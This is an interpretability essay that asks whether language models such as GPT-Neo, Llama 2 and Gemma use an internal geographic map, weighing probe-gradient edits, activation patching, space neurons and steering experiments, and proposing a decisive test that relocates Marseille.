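A language model can contain an accurate map that has no effect on its answers. Suppose that the activations for Lisbon include a feature for Portugal and a component along a direction that tracks latitude. The model can name Lisbon's country using only the Portugal feature. The latitude direction may exist simply because nearby places occur in similar texts, and later layers may ignore it. A probe or a comparison of distances would detect this direction whether or not later layers use it.

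Researchers can test whether a model uses this geometry by intervening, which means changing the activations partway through the network, running the remaining layers and checking whether the answer changes. For the result to be evidence of a map, the edit should change a place's position but not its country. If an edit moves Marseille to the north of France, the model should still say Marseille is in France, but should now put it north of Paris and nearer to London than to Barcelona. An edit that only changes the country in the answer could work even if the model had no map.

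### Moving cities along a probe's gradient

*More than Correlation* reports interventions on GPT-Neo and DeBERTa-v2, the two small models from its RSA. After fitting a probe for coordinates, the team computed how the probe's error $L$ depends on each entry of a city's activation vector $h$. They then changed the vector in repeated steps that reduce the error:

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} .$$

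These steps bring the probe's prediction closer to the city's true coordinates. Steps in the opposite direction push it further away.

To measure the effect, the team trained a classifier to name a city's country from the model's last layer, and edited the activations at an earlier layer. Accuracy rose steadily with edits towards the true coordinates, fell with edits away from them and did not change with random noise. Edits towards the true coordinates raised the correct country's logit (the classifier's raw score) by 0.122 on average, which multiplies the country's odds by about 1.13 if the other scores stay the same. When the team edited Tokyo's activations towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the logits for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not enough to change the classifier's answer.

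The classifier is not part of the language model, so the team also tested which next word GPT-Neo itself predicted after "[city] is located in the country of". They edited the layer 12 representation of the last token in the city's name, taking 80 steps in each direction.

| Measure | Towards the true coordinates | Away from them |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.0018 | falls to nearly 0 |
| Correct country among the top five words | +0.0035 | falls to nearly 0 |
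| Logit of the correct country | +0.0118 | −9.25 |

The gain in accuracy is statistically significant over 100 repetitions, but it amounts to only about one extra correct answer per 550 cities. The team suggest that GPT-Neo was already close to the best it could do, but their figures imply that accuracy started at about 0.50. The model was therefore wrong for about half of the cities, and better coordinates corrected almost none of these errors.

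The collapse in the other direction is large but hard to interpret. Because the error is squared, each step away from the target increases the error and makes the next step bigger. After 80 steps, the activations may be unlike any the model normally produces, which could make almost any answer go wrong. The team report a random-noise control for the classifier but not for the next word. A fair control would also need noise as large as the edit.

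### The same result without a map

Both experiments measure only which country the model or classifier names, so the edits may simply strengthen or weaken a country label. For a linear probe with predictions $\hat{y} = W^\top h$ and a squared error, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = 2W(\hat{y} - y) ,$$

so every edit moves the activations along the probe's own weights. If the probe gets its coordinates from country features, the edit changes country features.

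In this example, a model has four unrelated country features, and a probe's weights are the coordinates of each country's centre. A place in Japan starts with a value of 1 for the Japanese feature and 0 for the others. The last column shows the place's feature values after many small steps, when the probe's output is the centre of Spain.

| Feature | Latitude weight | Longitude weight | Before | After |
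|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 36 | 138 | 1 | 0.44 |
| South Korea | 36 | 128 | 0 | −0.49 |
| France | 46 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Spain | 40 | −4 | 0 | 0.48 |

The edit weakens both Asian features and strengthens both European ones, much as the edit to Tokyo weakened Asian countries and strengthened South American ones. But this model has no map, and South Korea weakens along with Japan only because the researcher's coordinates put the two countries close together. The regional pattern for Tokyo is therefore not evidence that GPT-Neo itself represents Japan as close to South Korea.

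This explanation needs no unusual assumption, because country features clearly affect answers. When Merin swapped a city's country component, Qwen2.5-7B named a different capital. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate information inside models, generally finds that researchers can change a city's country, continent and language separately. It does not test latitude or longitude.

The philosophical paper *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that true answers to geographical questions are the wrong measure of success for GPT-Neo and DeBERTa-v2, because these models learned only to predict text, without training on human feedback. If a model uses its map and places a little-known town in the wrong region, its answers should fit that wrong position. An edit that moves the town to its true coordinates would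 therefore move it away from where the model's map places it.

### Changing the coordinates a model gives

One way around this objection is to use the model's own answers as the target. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked Llama 2 for numbers such as the latitude of Küsnacht and looked for directions in its activations that predict its answers. They then moved the activations of 100 other entities along these directions in 80 steps and asked again.

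In Llama 2 13B, the stated longitude tends to follow the strength of the edit, but only loosely. The Spearman correlation between the two was 0.55, compared with 0.84 for birth years and 0.88 for elevations.

The edits also had large side effects. In Llama 2 7B, the average correlation was 0.65 for the property the researchers meant to change and 0.53 for the others. In the 13B model, the figures were 0.85 and 0.58. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that some directions represent large and small numbers in general. Moving a city along such a direction could raise its stated longitude, population and elevation together, which would not correspond to moving it on a map. Some side effects may reflect real correlations between properties such as latitude and population.

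Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, came closer to changing position alone. They used prompts about cities whose attributes Llama-2-7B usually gets right, and copied part of one city's activations into another's. If $h$ belongs to Paris, $h'$ belongs to Tokyo and the columns of $R$ span the directions for latitude, the edit is

$$h \leftarrow h + RR^\top (h' - h) .$$

Paris keeps everything outside these directions. The model should then give Tokyo's latitude for Paris but still say that people there speak French.

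The team found the directions by training $R$ on examples of the desired answers. One version rewarded only the change in the target attribute, while another also rewarded leaving the other attributes alone. These are the results for cities that were not in the training data:

| Attribute | Training goal | Target changes to the other city's value | Other attributes stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
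| Latitude | change only | 63.2% | 52.7% |
| | change and isolate | 47.6% | 91.4% |
| Longitude | change only | 56.6% | 50.3% |
| | change and isolate | 46.0% | 93.1% |
| Country | change only | 83.8% | 30.1% |
| | change and isolate | 65.6% | 82.7% |

With the stricter goal, the latitude Llama-2-7B gave changed as intended in almost half of the tests, while its other answers, including the country, mostly stayed the same. This is good evidence that its latitude answers do not depend on a country label alone.

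Coordinate answers are weaker evidence for a map, because a model could store "48" as an isolated fact about Paris and never use it to work out a distance. Latitude and longitude were also hard to separate with all five supervised methods. This could be because the model represents position as a whole, or because the directions these methods found partly control which number it prints. Questions about the direction and distance between places could distinguish these explanations.

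Training on the desired answers may add new information to a model instead of revealing what it already uses. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which extended this approach to Llama3-8B, warns of this risk with powerful methods. Testing on new cities reduces the risk but does not remove it.

### Switching off space neurons

Gurnee and Tegmark looked in the model's own weights for evidence that it uses this geometry. They found "space neurons", whose weights are close to the probe's direction. Unlike the probe, these neurons were not trained on coordinates, so they are better evidence that some part of the network responds to this direction. Their existence does not show that they affect the model's answers.

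In an appendix to the later version of their paper, they set one space neuron at a time to 0 in Llama-2-7B and ran the model on Wikipedia articles. They then listed the ten contexts where this most worsened the model's next-token prediction.

For one neuron in layer 20, all ten contexts were about climate. Seven of them required a code from the Köppen classification, such as "Aw" for a tropical savanna. In the worst case, the loss rose by 2.1, making the correct code about eight times less likely. For a second neuron in the same layer, seven of the ten contexts required "Europe" or the start of a phrase such as "Western Europe", for example after a description of Mount Etna as one of the continent's tallest active volcanoes.

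These neurons clearly contribute to some geographic predictions. But the first neuron could represent "tropical" and the second "European", and neither prediction requires information about distances between places. The ten worst contexts also don't show how much a neuron matters on average, and the appendix doesn't compare these effects with those of switching off random neurons.

The paper describes the neurons as very strong evidence that the model uses spatial features, but in its discussion it only conjectures that these features support a causal world model.

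### Curved representations that affect answers

The evidence for time is stronger. Gurnee and Tegmark fixed one time neuron at different values and changed which decade Llama-2-7B predicted for a famous song, film and book. Modell did this more systematically by steering along the curve that his Manifold Probe had found for release dates. He added the curve's vector for a target year $z$ to the activations at the last token of a title:

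$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha \, \hat\phi(z), \qquad \alpha = 100 .$$

He repeated this for 1,400 works, 70 target years and all 32 layers, then measured how often the model completed a sentence about the work with a year within two years of the target. Steering worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade, and had no effect from layer 20 onwards. It sometimes moved the answer to the target year. Except for targets in the 1950s, it rarely stopped the model from giving a year at all.

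Modell did not steer the model along his surface for US places. The result for dates makes such an experiment promising, but a release date is a single number that the model can output directly, whereas a question about two places requires it to combine two positions.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) traced a calculation of this kind in a task unrelated to geography: how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters so far in the current line on a low-dimensional curved surface. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, then twist this surface to estimate the distance to the end of the line. The model arranges its estimates at right angles to each other, so a simple linear rule is enough to determine whether to start a new line.

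Gurnee and colleagues confirmed this account with interventions and also found sequences of characters that disrupt the count. The equivalent for places would be to find attention heads that combine the positions of two cities and produce the distance or direction between them. No published study appears to have done this.

### Questions about nearness and direction

The closest work on nearness edits the words for distance rather than the places. In *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 2B sentences about 249 British towns and cities. One version described a town as "near the city of", and others gave a distance from five to a thousand miles. They copied activations from the "near" version into the others and measured how far this shifted the model's next-word predictions towards those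 for "near".

The effect was strongest in the early layers, at the last word of the number, such as "hundred" in "two hundred miles". Longer distances generally produced larger effects, but "a hundred miles" and "a thousand miles" were exceptions, perhaps because the model treats them less literally. These preliminary results show where Gemma processes a stated distance. The town's position did not change, so the results don't show whether the model compares that position with those of other cities.

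*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether changing a represented position changes the model's answer, though it uses objects in small scenes described in text rather than places. The researchers moved an object's representation within a three-dimensional subspace and asked the model for the object's direction. The answer matched the edit in 446 of 600 cases (74.3%). It matched every time for "above", "below" and "left", in 79% of cases for "right" and in 62% for "in front", but in only 5% for "behind".

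The researchers suspect that simple words such as "left" correspond more cleanly to a single direction they can steer. If so, the edit may work partly by promoting the word itself, and a model could answer "left" without changing its layout of the scene. Testing the edit on questions that need a different word, such as which of two objects is closer, would rule this out.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

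A decisive test would move one place within its country and then ask several unrelated questions. Researchers could fit a surface $\hat\phi$ to other places, as Modell did, and edit the activations for Marseille as follows:

$$h' = h + (I - P)\bigl[\hat\phi(z') - \hat\phi(z)\bigr] .$$

Here $z$ is Marseille's true location and $z'$ is the new one. $P$ projects onto the directions that distinguish countries, so $I - P$ removes them from the edit. The new location could be farmland near the Belgian border, about 750 km to the north. An empty spot is better than another city's position because then the edit can't copy facts about that city.

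| Question about Marseille | Before | After, if the model uses a map |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is it in? | France | France |
| Is it north or south of Paris? | South | North |
| Is it nearer to London or Barcelona? | Barcelona | London |
| In which direction is Lyon? | North | South |
| Which football club plays there? | Olympique de Marseille | Olympique de Marseille |

The first and last questions check that the edit has not replaced Marseille with something else. The other three each have a different answer based on the same new position, so making a single word or number more likely could not produce all of them. Edits of the same size in random directions would show how often the answers change by accident.

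The model could still produce this whole pattern using only labels for regions within France. Researchers would also need to move the place by 20 or 30 km within one region and ask which of two nearby towns is closer. If the model uses a continuous map, its preference should shift gradually and reverse roughly where the two towns are equally far away. If it uses only region labels, its preference should not change until the place crosses a regional border.

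The model must be able to answer such questions. The three small models that Tiblias and colleagues tested chose the person living closest only about half the time, so a larger recent model would be better to test. A model may also answer without using the map. In the night-sky study, models stated the coordinates of stars far more precisely than their spherical representation would allow.

A failed edit would be hard to interpret because the model might keep a second copy of the location at another token, or later layers might undo the change. Heinzerling and Inui edited five layers at once for this reason. They also ask whether a model compares two birth years wrongly when its representations put them in the wrong order, which researchers could study without any edits. The equivalent test for places would be whether a model that represents two distant cities as too close together also underestimates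 the distance between them.
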